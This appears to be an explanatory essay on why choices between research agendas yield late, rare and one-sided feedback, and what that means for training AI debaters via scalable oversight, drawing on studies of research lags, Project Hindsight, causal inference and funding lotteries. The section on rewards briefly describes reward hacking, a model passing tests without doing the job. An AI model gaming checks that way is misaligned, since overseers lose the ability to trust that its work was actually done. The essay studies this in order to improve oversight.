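# Delayed, Sparse and Counterfactual Feedback on Research-Direction Decisions

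## What a research-direction decision is and what training AI debaters requires

A research-direction decision is a choice of which research agenda or strategy to put people, money and time into. A funding agency makes one when it backs vaccines over drugs for a disease, and a company makes one when it assigns forty engineers to a single line of work for three years. People have trouble learning from these decisions because the results take years and depend on luck, money and execution as well as on the choice, and because the rejected agenda is usually never tried.

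Anyone who wants to train an AI system to make these choices or advise on them faces the same difficulty. One candidate method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge and training rewards the winner. This training needs some signal of which side deserved to win. That signal is easy to get for a mathematics problem but hard to get for a choice between research agendas, mostly because of how research works and only partly because of how AI works.

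### Directions, experiments and results

A laboratory makes a research-direction decision when it chooses, for example, to study how language models store facts internally instead of building better tests of their behaviour. Within that programme, a researcher then picks a model, a dataset and a measurement. If she picks badly, she often knows within days and can run the alternative the next week with some more computing time. Checking a result is narrower still. It means finding out whether the proof holds and whether someone else gets the same numbers when rerunning the code.

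Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, draws a similar line in its taxonomy of AI research work, which has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. "Decide" covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the taxonomy to sort what OpenAI's coding agents do. The line blurs when a single training run uses most of a year's computing budget, because choosing the run then amounts to choosing the direction. Direction decisions also recur, because a laboratory has to keep deciding whether to continue an agenda it has started.

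The outcome of a research-direction decision is what the chosen direction eventually produced, as judged at a stated date. Decision quality is how good the choice was given what the chooser could know at the time, so a good decision can have a bad outcome, and vice versa.

### Why the question is live

AI systems now do a good deal of research work, but people still choose the directions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wrote that "people still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When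 AI builds itself* also describes delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). By its estimate, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. The human lead in ideas has also narrowed a little. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, the September model, but said they worked out some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Staff still rate AI below themselves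 at picking promising research directions, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One of them doubted that this would last long.

These success rates would almost never cover a choice of research agenda. In its September analysis, OpenAI scored agents on tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome, meaning a correct answer that can be known independently of the judge. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

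*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) attempts to measure this kind of judgment by testing how well models assess proposals for AI safety research, each smaller than an agenda but larger than a single experiment. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Among the revised judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence, agreement reached 68%. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in score, on which the paper estimates expert accuracy at 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. No other model did clearly better than chance, though the test did not include GPT-6 Astra.

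The correct answers in this benchmark are researchers' preferences. A model with a perfect score would have learned to agree with experienced researchers, which could be quite useful, but the benchmark has no data on whether the projects those researchers prefer are the ones that succeed.

### How a model learns from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and the training algorithm receives a number for the attempt, called the reward. Over many thousands of attempts, the algorithm changes the model to make highly rewarded attempts more probable. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what its designers wanted, so an incorrect reward changes the model just as efficiently as a correct one.

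In reinforcement learning from verifiable answers, a simple program computes the reward. For example, the model might get 1 if its answer to a mathematics problem matches the one on file, or if its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore comes directly, or almost directly, from ground truth. The model may still learn to write code that passes the tests without doing the job. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned instead of doing the task better. An engineer who notices the problem can usually write a better test.

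Summaries, essays and research proposals have no reference answer to grade against, so a developer can have a second model judge them by written instructions and use its rating as the reward. These ratings are immediate and available in any quantity, but they are only as good as the judge. If the judge overrates confident prose, the model being trained will learn to write confidently. Judges can also be swayed by the order in which they see the options. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points.

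The online essay *reinforcement learning agency and taste* argues that the main bottleneck in learning research taste is how much control a learner has over its own exploration before feedback arrives, not whether the reward is verifiable. It points out that people acquire scientific judgment from noisy, partial feedback. On the conventional view, as the essay describes it, reliable reinforcement learning requires verifiable rewards, and their absence explains why models have improved steadily at proofs and code while lagging in writing and long-term research taste. If the essay is right, a training signal can be much less reliable than an answer key and still be useful, as long as it carries some information about whether the choice was a good one.

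### Debate, verdicts and self-play

Debate is an attempt to get good rewards from a judge who could not evaluate the answer alone. The wider problem is called scalable oversight. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. Someone who does not understand the science cannot give useful feedback on the report without help from AI.

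In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the method as a game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, a human in the original proposal, reads the whole exchange and decides who won. This verdict is available as soon as the debate ends. One instruction they suggested for the judge was that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing."

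The training process can turn the verdict into a reward by giving the winner +1 and the loser −1, which makes the game zero-sum. If the judge picks a debater with probability p, that debater's expected reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so training pushes the debater to increase p. Whether its claims are true affects its reward only through the judge and through the opponent, which has an incentive to expose falsehoods.

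Debaters can learn by self-play, as the programs that mastered Go did. One model takes both sides, so its opponent is always as strong as it is. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues proposed training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, a user can ask a question and take the model's opening answer without staging a debate.

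### What debate was supposed to achieve

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in one setting and fail in another. If it holds, they hoped, both debaters do best at the game's equilibrium by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, ordinary training can get near that equilibrium, and the resulting systems are about as strong as systems trained with no safety measures. The judge would then get honest information well beyond what the judge could work out alone.

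An example from the paper shows how a weak judge might manage this. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and the range shrinks until it holds a single number, which the judge can test. A false total loses against a good opponent, so Alice does best to state the true one.

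Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, gives a more general account of how debate can help a judge. A judge limited to fast computation can settle the problems in a class called NP by checking one proposed solution. With optimal debaters and enough turns, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. Mathematicians widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, since no practical system plays optimally and human judges are not algorithms.

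"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two debaters who could see the whole picture each committed to a digit, one true and one false, and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The truthful debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% on random pixels, and the truthful debater won 85.2% of the time. The debaters found their moves by search, without any training. Later work has trained language models to debate, mostly on questions where the experimenters have the correct answer.

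In both demonstrations, the argument ends at a number or pixel that the judge can look at and neither debater can fake. Irving and colleagues said that debate needs such an endpoint. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. When a laboratory chooses a research agenda, the outcome is likewise unknown, so debaters can argue only about the odds.

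Chance creates another problem, which the paper raises about simulations. Debaters can check a long deterministic simulation by repeatedly halving it, much as they check the count of primes. If each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose outcomes that each look plausible but together lead to a very improbable result. Irving and colleagues left open what a natural debate protocol for this case would look like. A pitch for a research agenda very often has this form, claiming that the method will work, then it will scale, and then other people will adopt it.

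### Agenda X or agenda Y

For example, a laboratory has enough money to fund agenda X or agenda Y, but not both. One AI debater argues for X and another argues for Y. The judge picks X, so the laboratory puts its people and money into X, and nobody works on Y. Eight years later, X has either succeeded or failed by a standard the laboratory wrote down at the start.

In an invented example, a good chooser's picks succeed 10% of the time and an ordinary chooser's picks succeed 5% of the time. These percentages are their hit rates. The "chooser" is whatever produces the pick, here the debaters and the judge together.

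The good chooser succeeds twice as often, which gives five extra successes over a hundred decisions, and these may be worth a great deal. But a single outcome does little to show which kind of chooser made the pick, because ninety of the good chooser's hundred picks fail, against ninety-five of the ordinary one's. Suppose an observer considers the two kinds equally likely, and the first pick fails. The probability that the chooser is a good one drops from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), about 49%. A success would raise it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), about 67%, but successes are rare.

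Judging an agenda when the decision is made is no easier. Suppose an agenda pays off only if each of its eight years goes well, and that the years are independent. An agenda with a 10% chance of paying off then has about a 75% chance of success each year (0.75^8 ≈ 0.10), and one with a 5% chance has about 69%. In both agendas, each individual year will probably go well, so to pick the better one, the judge has to notice that the other's years are slightly less likely to go well.

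The debater who argued for X got its +1 reward within moments of the verdict, eight years before anyone could know whether X would succeed.

### What a useful training signal needs

For training to make the debaters better at such choices, the reward needs four properties.

- It arrives in time, while developers are still training the model or at least still using it. The outcome of X arrives after eight years, when the laboratory will long since have replaced the model that argued for it.
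- It comes often, because the algorithm needs many scored attempts before skill stands out from luck. A laboratory makes few decisions of this size, and at hit rates of 10% and 5% nearly all of them end in failure whoever chose.
- It tracks decision quality, so that better choices earn more on average. A verdict registers what persuaded the judge, and an outcome mixes the merit of the choice with luck, money and execution.
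- It covers both options, because a lesson about choosing X over Y requires some comparison of the two. Y has no outcome, since nobody funded it.

The judge's verdicts are quick and plentiful, and they compare X with Y directly. Their value depends on whether the judge can recognise a good decision, and research directions have no known correct answers to check the judge against. The eventual outcome is a real-world result rather than someone's opinion, but it is late and rare, and it exists only for X.

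An intermediate option is to use the early reception of the work. *TastyBench*, an early-stage attempt to measure research taste in language models, uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. Citations are plentiful and arrive in months instead of decades, but they exist only for papers that were written, and the benchmark's creators suspect that they are a flawed proxy for the ability to choose good projects.

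## How long research outcomes take to arrive

In the example of agendas X and Y, the laboratory waited eight years for its result. Medical research usually takes longer to bring benefits. Researchers and policymakers often say that research takes 17 years, on average, to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 studies of delays in health research and found three estimates of 17 years, each of a different delay.

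Balas and Boren added up the lengths of several stages, taken from several studies. One stage had a range of 6 to 13 years, so the total ranges from 17 to 23 years. Grant, Green and Mason started with five advances in newborn care and followed citations back through four generations of papers. This took them back 13 years for artificial surfactant, which keeps premature babies' lungs from collapsing, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 years for the other three. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market.

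Other lags in the review show how much depends on where the clock starts and stops:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of an AIDS trial | Publication of the results | 5.5 (median) |
| Start of clinical testing of a drug | US marketing approval | 7.5 |
| Publication of research | UK clinical guideline | 8 (median), range 0 to 49 |
| First description of a treatment | A paper on it with over 1,000 citations | 24 (median), middle half 14 to 44 |
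| Research that made a drug possible | Drug on the market | 28 (average), range 11 to 67 |

Morris and colleagues suggest that several averages might agree on 17 years because researchers tend to miss the longest lags. Citation indexes, archives and people's memories go back only so far.

Clinical trials with null or negative results took six to eight years to appear in print, compared with four to five years for trials with positive results. The trials published by a given date will therefore include too high a proportion of successes, even if every trial eventually gets published.

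### Recognition by prize committees and other scientists

The Nobel Prizes give a longer series, because the start and end dates of each delay are fairly clear. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) counts the years from the publication of each prize-winning discovery to the award.

| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
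|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

The wait for a Nobel Prize in physics grew by about 1.2% a year, a rate that doubles it in a little under 60 years. Peter Higgs and François Englert shared the 2013 prize for theoretical work from the 1960s, a year after experimenters at CERN found the Higgs boson.

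A discovery can win a prize late because the evidence took a long time to arrive, or because other discoveries were ahead of it, since the committee can honour at most two at once. Becattini and colleagues think that groundbreaking discoveries in fundamental science have become rarer. They considered the opposite explanation, that important discoveries have become so common that the committee has a backlog, but rejected it partly because recent decades seem to contain no more discoveries on the scale of relativity than earlier ones. If recognition now takes decades, though, some of the biggest recent discoveries may not look big yet, which weakens this argument.

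The wait also depends on the kind of discovery. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) separates things scientists observed before they understood what they were from things they predicted and then observed. Once a discovery was complete, the Nobel Committee took more than twice as long to reward the first kind. Following the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, the paper attributes this to scientists being less certain about a phenomenon nobody had a concept for, which would mean that less expected results tend to wait longer for credit.

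Most research wins no prize, but other scientists may cite it. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched about 22 million papers from more than a century for ones that other scientists ignored for years and then cited heavily. Their measure, the beauty coefficient, compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they subtracted the actual number of citations from the line's value and divided the result by the actual number, or by 1 if there were none. The coefficient is the sum of these ratios. A paper whose citations rise by the same number each year scores 0. A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets ten, scores 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. If it has none until its twentieth year and then gets twenty,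 it scores 190.

The highest score, 11,600, belongs to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption in solutions, whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002. The same happened in 2007 for Hummers and Offeman's 1958 paper on making graphitic oxide, and in 2002 for Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. Despite Einstein's fame, citations of his 1935 paper with Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics did not begin to rise sharply until 1994.

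Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between such papers and ordinary ones. The scores form a continuous range, and a simulation that reshuffled citations among physics papers while keeping their order in time produced no score above 30. The great majority of papers score low, and nearly 90% had already passed their peak and declined sharply. Early citations, the signal that the TastyBench benchmark uses, would therefore be a reasonable guide to most papers but a very poor guide to some very important ones, because before their citations take off, these have much the same record as papers that never prove useful.

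### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two American government studies traced useful technology back to the research behind it. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. Much of the difference comes from how far back each study looked.

The Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and it set up Project Hindsight to find out which research had been useful and why. The study covered twenty weapon systems and other military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, sea mines, a navigation satellite and a transport aircraft. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report* (1969), teams of military scientists and engineers examined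 each system for science or technology that its predecessor had not used. They asked the system's engineers where each new idea had come from, then asked each source the same question until they reached the originator.

The teams counted "events", which they defined as the conception of a new idea together with the work that first showed it was feasible. They counted only contributions made after the Second World War, and each team had about three months per system. They documented 710 events, which the report estimates is between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search might have found.

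Of these 710 events, 91% were technology and 9% were science. Most of the science was directed, meaning it was done to solve a particular problem. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, attributed only two events (0.3%) to undirected science.

*Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news report from the time, describes scientists' criticism of this and says that federal officials were considering a similar investigation of basic research. The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, then sponsored its own study in direct response to the preliminary Hindsight report, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019).

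The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the events behind five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a chemical technique for trapping unstable molecules). The earliest events dated from the 1850s. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine reports that about 70% of the events were "non-mission" research, the study's term for work without a specific application in view. This research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

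That last figure largely explains Hindsight's result. Development began on the Bullpup missile in 1954 and on the Hound Dog missile in 1956. If the undirected research behind them also peaked 20 to 30 years earlier, it peaked between 1924 and 1936, well before Hindsight's window opened in 1945. Hindsight's own data fit this account. Directed basic research took a median of nine years to reach a weapon system, so work done after 1945 had time to reach weapons by the early 1960s. Undirected research could take 20 years or more, so a discovery made in 1946 might have reached a weapon only as the teams were finishing their interviews.

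The two studies also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the time window. Hindsight counted only what was new relative to the previous weapon, which excluded any science that both generations shared. Its definition of an event favoured ideas that led to engineering work, while the TRACES definition of non-mission research may have been too generous. Events also counted equally, whatever their importance. One of Hindsight's few basic-science events was the creation of the transistor, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out, and it counted as much as a minor improvement to a component. Each study's result also suited its sponsor. The Defense Department wanted efficient production of technology, and the National Science Foundation had a budget for basic research to defend.

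The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of the whole body of scientific knowledge, and it noted that the teams had studied only successes. It wrote that undirected research had been of "immense value" over 50 years or more. If the teams had counted each use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations in the twenty systems, those uses would have far outnumbered the recent events. The Office also credited undirected research with training many of the people who did the directed work.

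In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps did a similar search, tracing the top ten clinical advances in heart and lung medicine and surgery since 1945 back to the publications behind them. For the electrocardiogram, Morris and colleagues list a lag of 306 years. A study with a twenty-year window would have missed nearly all of that history.

### How the date changes the grade

Hindsight and TRACES graded the same 1930s physics differently because different people looked back over a different number of years. An outcome therefore needs a stated date, as in "agenda X had produced a working treatment by year ten".

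A laboratory that fixes its grading date in advance also favours some agendas over others, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose it grades all its directions after ten years. By Hindsight's figures, a little over half of the directed research that eventually reached a weapon would have done so by then, but hardly any of the undirected research would have. Anyone whose career depended on those grades would learn to choose directed research, as would a model rewarded according to them.

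Evaluating research later only partly solves this. A fifty-year horizon gives slow research time to produce results, but it also gives other people time to contribute, which makes the effect of the original choice harder to isolate. With a long enough horizon, even Newton would get credit for the torpedo. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine raises the related possibility that later studies would need ever longer horizons to keep finding the contribution of basic science that TRACES found.

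People who agree on what research produced may still disagree on how much it was worth if they assume different lags, because benefits are worth less when they come later. A British study of heart research, which shares two authors with the 17-year review, assumed a lag of 17 years and estimated a return of 9% a year from health improvements. The estimate rose to 13% with a lag of 10 years and fell to 6% with a lag of 25 years.

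During a long wait, the field and the people in it also change. Pearson died in 1936, so he learned nothing from what happened to his paper in 2002. A funding official who backs a project at 50 will probably have retired before a 20-year result comes in. An institution can keep records and learn in its officials' place, but its lessons will come from choices made when the instruments, costs and competitors were different.

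Late success may also have little to do with the original reasons for the work. Eugene Garfield proposed an index of scientific citations in 1955, and the paper drew little attention for almost fifty years. Ke and colleagues traced its revival to Garfield's later articles, which influential papers on network science and the misuse of journal rankings had cited. After 2000, the papers citing the 1955 paper were largely about the "impact factor", a measure of a journal's average citations. A committee in 1955 could have judged the proposal well as a tool for finding literature, but would have had no way to foresee this later interest in it. More generally, among the thousand papers with the highest beauty coefficients, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

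Funders can learn from late outcomes about whole classes of research, for example that undirected work often takes decades to produce useful results. This helps them decide how much of their budget to spend on such work, but it helps much less with choosing between two particular agendas.

### Whether faster research would remove the delay

The existing figures suggest that AI could shorten some stages of research a lot and others hardly at all, so these lags may still matter even if AI speeds up research. However, *How long does biomedical research take* notes that researchers have paid little attention to how long each stage takes.

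In the AIDS trials, the median time from registration to completion was 2.6 years. The investigators then took 1.4 years to submit a paper, and the journal took 0.8 years to publish it. An AI system that analyses data and drafts papers could plausibly cut the 1.4 years to a few weeks. It would shorten the 2.6 years much less, because investigators would still have to recruit patients and wait for their outcomes.

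Drugs show a similar pattern. Clinical testing and approval took about 7.5 years in one American sample, while the whole path from first synthesising a chemical to approval took 11.5 years in another. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that only about a third of the time comes before testing in people. Better predictions might still save time by keeping hopeless drugs out of trials.

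Doctors and regulators then have to act on the results. Experts took six years to turn a review of the evidence for clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks into a standard recommendation. Doctors gave heart-attack patients preventive lidocaine for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. It isn't clear that producing more evidence faster would have helped in either case. Governments can shorten some of these delays, as Japan did when it changed its policy on drug approvals.

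The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence for the optimists. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses how the usual 17 years might shrink to 17 months or less. Vaccination began in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments spent enormous sums, regulators reviewed data as it came in, and the virus was so widespread that trials quickly gathered enough infections to compare the groups. Few research agendas will have these advantages. The vaccines also drew on decades of earlier work on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses, so the lag is much longer if measured from that work.

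The reply is strongest for research done mostly on computers. A laboratory can test a new way of training language models in weeks and put it into a product within months. Some of this research still has to wait for outside developments. A method for supervising AI systems more capable than people can get its real test only when such systems exist, although faster progress would bring them sooner too. Faster research in neighbouring fields might likewise shorten the wait for papers like Pearson's.

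Speeding up laboratory work but not the trials and adoption that follow can lead a laboratory to choose more new agendas before it learns how an earlier one turned out. Suppose an eight-year agenda consists of three years of laboratory work followed by five years of trials and adoption, and AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster. The agenda now takes 5.3 years, about a third less. But if the laboratory chooses a new agenda each time it finishes the laboratory work on the last one, the number of further choices it makes before learning the outcome of the first rises from two to seventeen.

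## Why the path not taken is never observed

A laboratory that funded agenda X knows after eight years what X produced. To know whether X was the better choice, it would also have to know what agenda Y would have produced, which it cannot learn by waiting longer.

Statisticians describe this problem using potential outcomes, a framework that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out and credited to another statistician, Donald Rubin. Let V(X) be the value of everything that exists at year eight if the laboratory chooses X, and let V(Y) be the value of everything that exists at year eight if it chooses Y. The counterfactual impact of choosing X over Y is then

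V(X) − V(Y).

Suppose V(X) is 30 on some agreed scale. If V(Y) would have been 10, the laboratory gained 20 by choosing X. If V(Y) would have been 50, it lost 20. In both cases, the laboratory observes only the 30.

Nobody can observe the outcomes of both options for the same unit, which here means the same laboratory at the same moment of choice. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, so nobody can observe the score the child would have got that year from the standard programme.

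Anyone can learn what a light switch does by flicking it and comparing, but only if the room a minute ago is a good stand-in for the room now and flicking the switch has no lasting effect on the room. Research agendas meet neither condition. If a laboratory finishes X and then starts Y, it will see how Y goes with newer instruments and with people who have spent eight years on X. That may be worth doing, but it won't show what Y would have produced if the laboratory had started it eight years earlier.

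Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Asking whether X was a good choice is therefore incomplete without saying what else the laboratory could have done. If the laboratory chose one of ten candidate agendas, it never observes the outcomes of the other nine.

### What else affects the result

The laboratory does see V(X), but that value depends on the team that carried out X, its budget, its luck and what rival groups were doing, as well as on the agenda itself. This matters because people often judge agendas by comparing the results of different groups.

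In an invented example, an agenda succeeds if its central idea is right and the team manages to make it work. The idea behind X has a 20% chance of being right, and the idea behind Y has a 40% chance. A strong team can make a correct idea work 75% of the time, and a weak team 25% of the time. The chances of success are then:

| | Strong team | Weak team |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda X | 15% | 5% |
| Agenda Y | 30% | 10% |

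Research direction Y can be twice as likely to succeed as direction X for any given team and still have a lower observed success rate. If the strong teams all work on X, perhaps because it suits equipment they already own, and the weak teams all work on Y, X might succeed 15% of the time and Y only 10%.

Holland calls a raw gap like this the prima facie causal effect. Choosing X over Y cut the strong teams' chance of success by 15 points, from 30% to 15%, but strong teams would have done 20 points better than weak teams on Y. The raw gap is the sum of these two differences, so it favors X by 5 points.

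Luck would confuse the comparison even if the teams were identical. If one strong team tries X and another tries Y, and their results are independent, both teams fail about 60% of the time. When only one team succeeds, it is the one on X, the worse agenda, about 29% of the time.

Funding has much the same effect as skill. Funders also tend to give more money to agendas they already believe in, and that money may help cause the success they expected.

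Rival groups affect both values. *The simple economics of research portfolios* points out that many possible strategies for solving a scientific problem are public knowledge, so other groups may well be working on X or Y already. A rival working on X could publish first or supply a result the laboratory needs. If the laboratory had chosen Y, somebody else might have made the same discoveries about X, in which case choosing X added little.

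### Rejected agendas produce no results

Machine-learning researchers call data selectively labelled when results, or labels, exist only for the options somebody chose. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives lending, bail and hiring as examples. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan, and a company learns how well someone does a job only if it hires them.

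Suppose two funding committees each consider 100 proposals and fund ten, of which six succeed. None of the 90 proposals that the first committee rejected would have succeeded, but 30 of the 90 that the second rejected would have. The second committee was much worse at spotting good proposals, yet both have a hit rate of 60%.

Feedback of this kind is one-sided. A committee that overrates some kind of research will fund it, see it fail and perhaps change its mind, but a committee that underrates it won't fund it and so will never see the evidence that would correct the mistake. No one will blame the committee either, because there is no failed project to point to. If the committee cares about its hit rate, it has a reason to reject anything doubtful.

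Applicants can make the problem worse by changing what they propose. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models decision-makers whose published rules change the population they judge. For example, researchers who know that a funder dislikes a topic may stop proposing work on it, so the funder doesn't even have rejected proposals to reconsider.

According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, standard statistical corrections for biased samples often fail on selectively labeled data, even when analysts can see everything the decision-makers saw. Many of these corrections give extra weight to accepted cases that resemble rejected ones, which doesn't help if no similar case was ever accepted.

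Research on grant review has the same gap, because reviewers score every application but only funded projects produce results. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) discusses a 2018 study in which Barnett and colleagues asked whether applications that divided reviewers later received more citations. They had citation data for only 227 of 2,063 applications. Most of the proposals that one reviewer loved and the others disliked were probably among the rest.

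Wang got around this by studying a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of rejected papers, many of which are later cited. Wang used these papers to test the reasoning behind "golden tickets", which let one reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The study ranked 10,625 rejected papers in different ways and compared the top papers from each ranking. In the main comparison, the papers with the highest average scores later placed 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than the papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Wang could find later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers. Rejected papers also report completed research, whereas a rejected agenda may never lead to any.

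### Choosing at random

One way around the Fundamental Problem is to estimate the average effect of funding instead of its effect on each proposal. If a funder picks at random from a large group of proposals, the funded and unfunded groups will have similar teams, ideas and luck on average. Any later difference between the groups is an estimate of the average effect of funding.

Randomising is easier to defend when the funder's own ranking is unreliable. In an Australian analysis cited by Wang, Graves and colleagues estimated that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that several funders, including the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy, now draw lots among proposals that pass reviewers' screening. About 60% of applicants for the British Academy's small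 research grants reach the draw.

New Zealand's Health Research Council began a funding lottery in 2013, and Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used it as an experiment in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (2024). They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Those who won funding published 0.95 times as many papers as those who didn't, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants might have cut publications by a third or raised them by more than a third. The result for citations was similarly unclear.

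A more informative trial would be slow. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) works through a hypothetical trial comparing a lottery with an ordinary panel at a British health-research programme. The trial would need 264 funded studies to have a 90% chance of detecting a moderate gain in patient benefit, or 1,320 applications if a fifth are funded. A funder that could enter 180 applications a year would take 7.3 years to award the grants, and the final results would arrive in about year 17 at the earliest.

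Even then, the laboratory would not know whether to choose X or Y. The trial would estimate an average over many projects, and these two agendas may be nothing like the average. Holland warns that if we care about one particular unit, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

A lottery also covers only the proposals that pass the screen, so it provides no results for the ones reviewers rejected before the draw. Funders could loosen the screen, but then they would more often fund a proposal that is clearly worse than one they turned down. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* makes this objection to existing lotteries. Some losing applicants will also find money elsewhere and do the work anyway, which shrinks the difference between winners and losers.

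Funders sometimes get money to fund proposals they would normally reject. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act allowed the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute to fund 165 such proposals. Wang reports that their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants funded in the usual way. This is some evidence that the institute had been turning down good work. But it didn't choose the 165 at random, so they may have been better than most of its rejects.

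Choosing projects by lottery within one funding scheme doesn't make them comparable with projects funded by another. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which draws lots among speculative proposals. Its projects had a wider spread of citation outcomes than conventional grants, and about a quarter of grant-holders said they had not achieved their original objectives. But the programme and conventional grants offer different amounts of money for different lengths of time, and they probably attract different applicants.

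### Pursuing both at once

A laboratory with enough money could fund both X and Y and see both results. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that the US Air Force had the clearest case for this when it wanted a large technical advance, did not know which approach was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. One of his examples was the Manhattan Project.

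The Manhattan Project needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium, or plutonium, discovered in 1941. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the project's leaders, wrote that five methods of separating uranium looked equally promising. He warned that anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). The project soon narrowed the five to two, electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion, and worked on plutonium as a backup.

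By the spring of 1944, neither gaseous diffusion nor electromagnetic separation had enriched uranium enough. In June, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, suggested adding thermal diffusion, which the project had discarded at the start as less promising. Thermal diffusion could not enrich the uranium enough on its own, but it could enrich it slightly before the other plants took over. By April 1945 the best arrangement was to run uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

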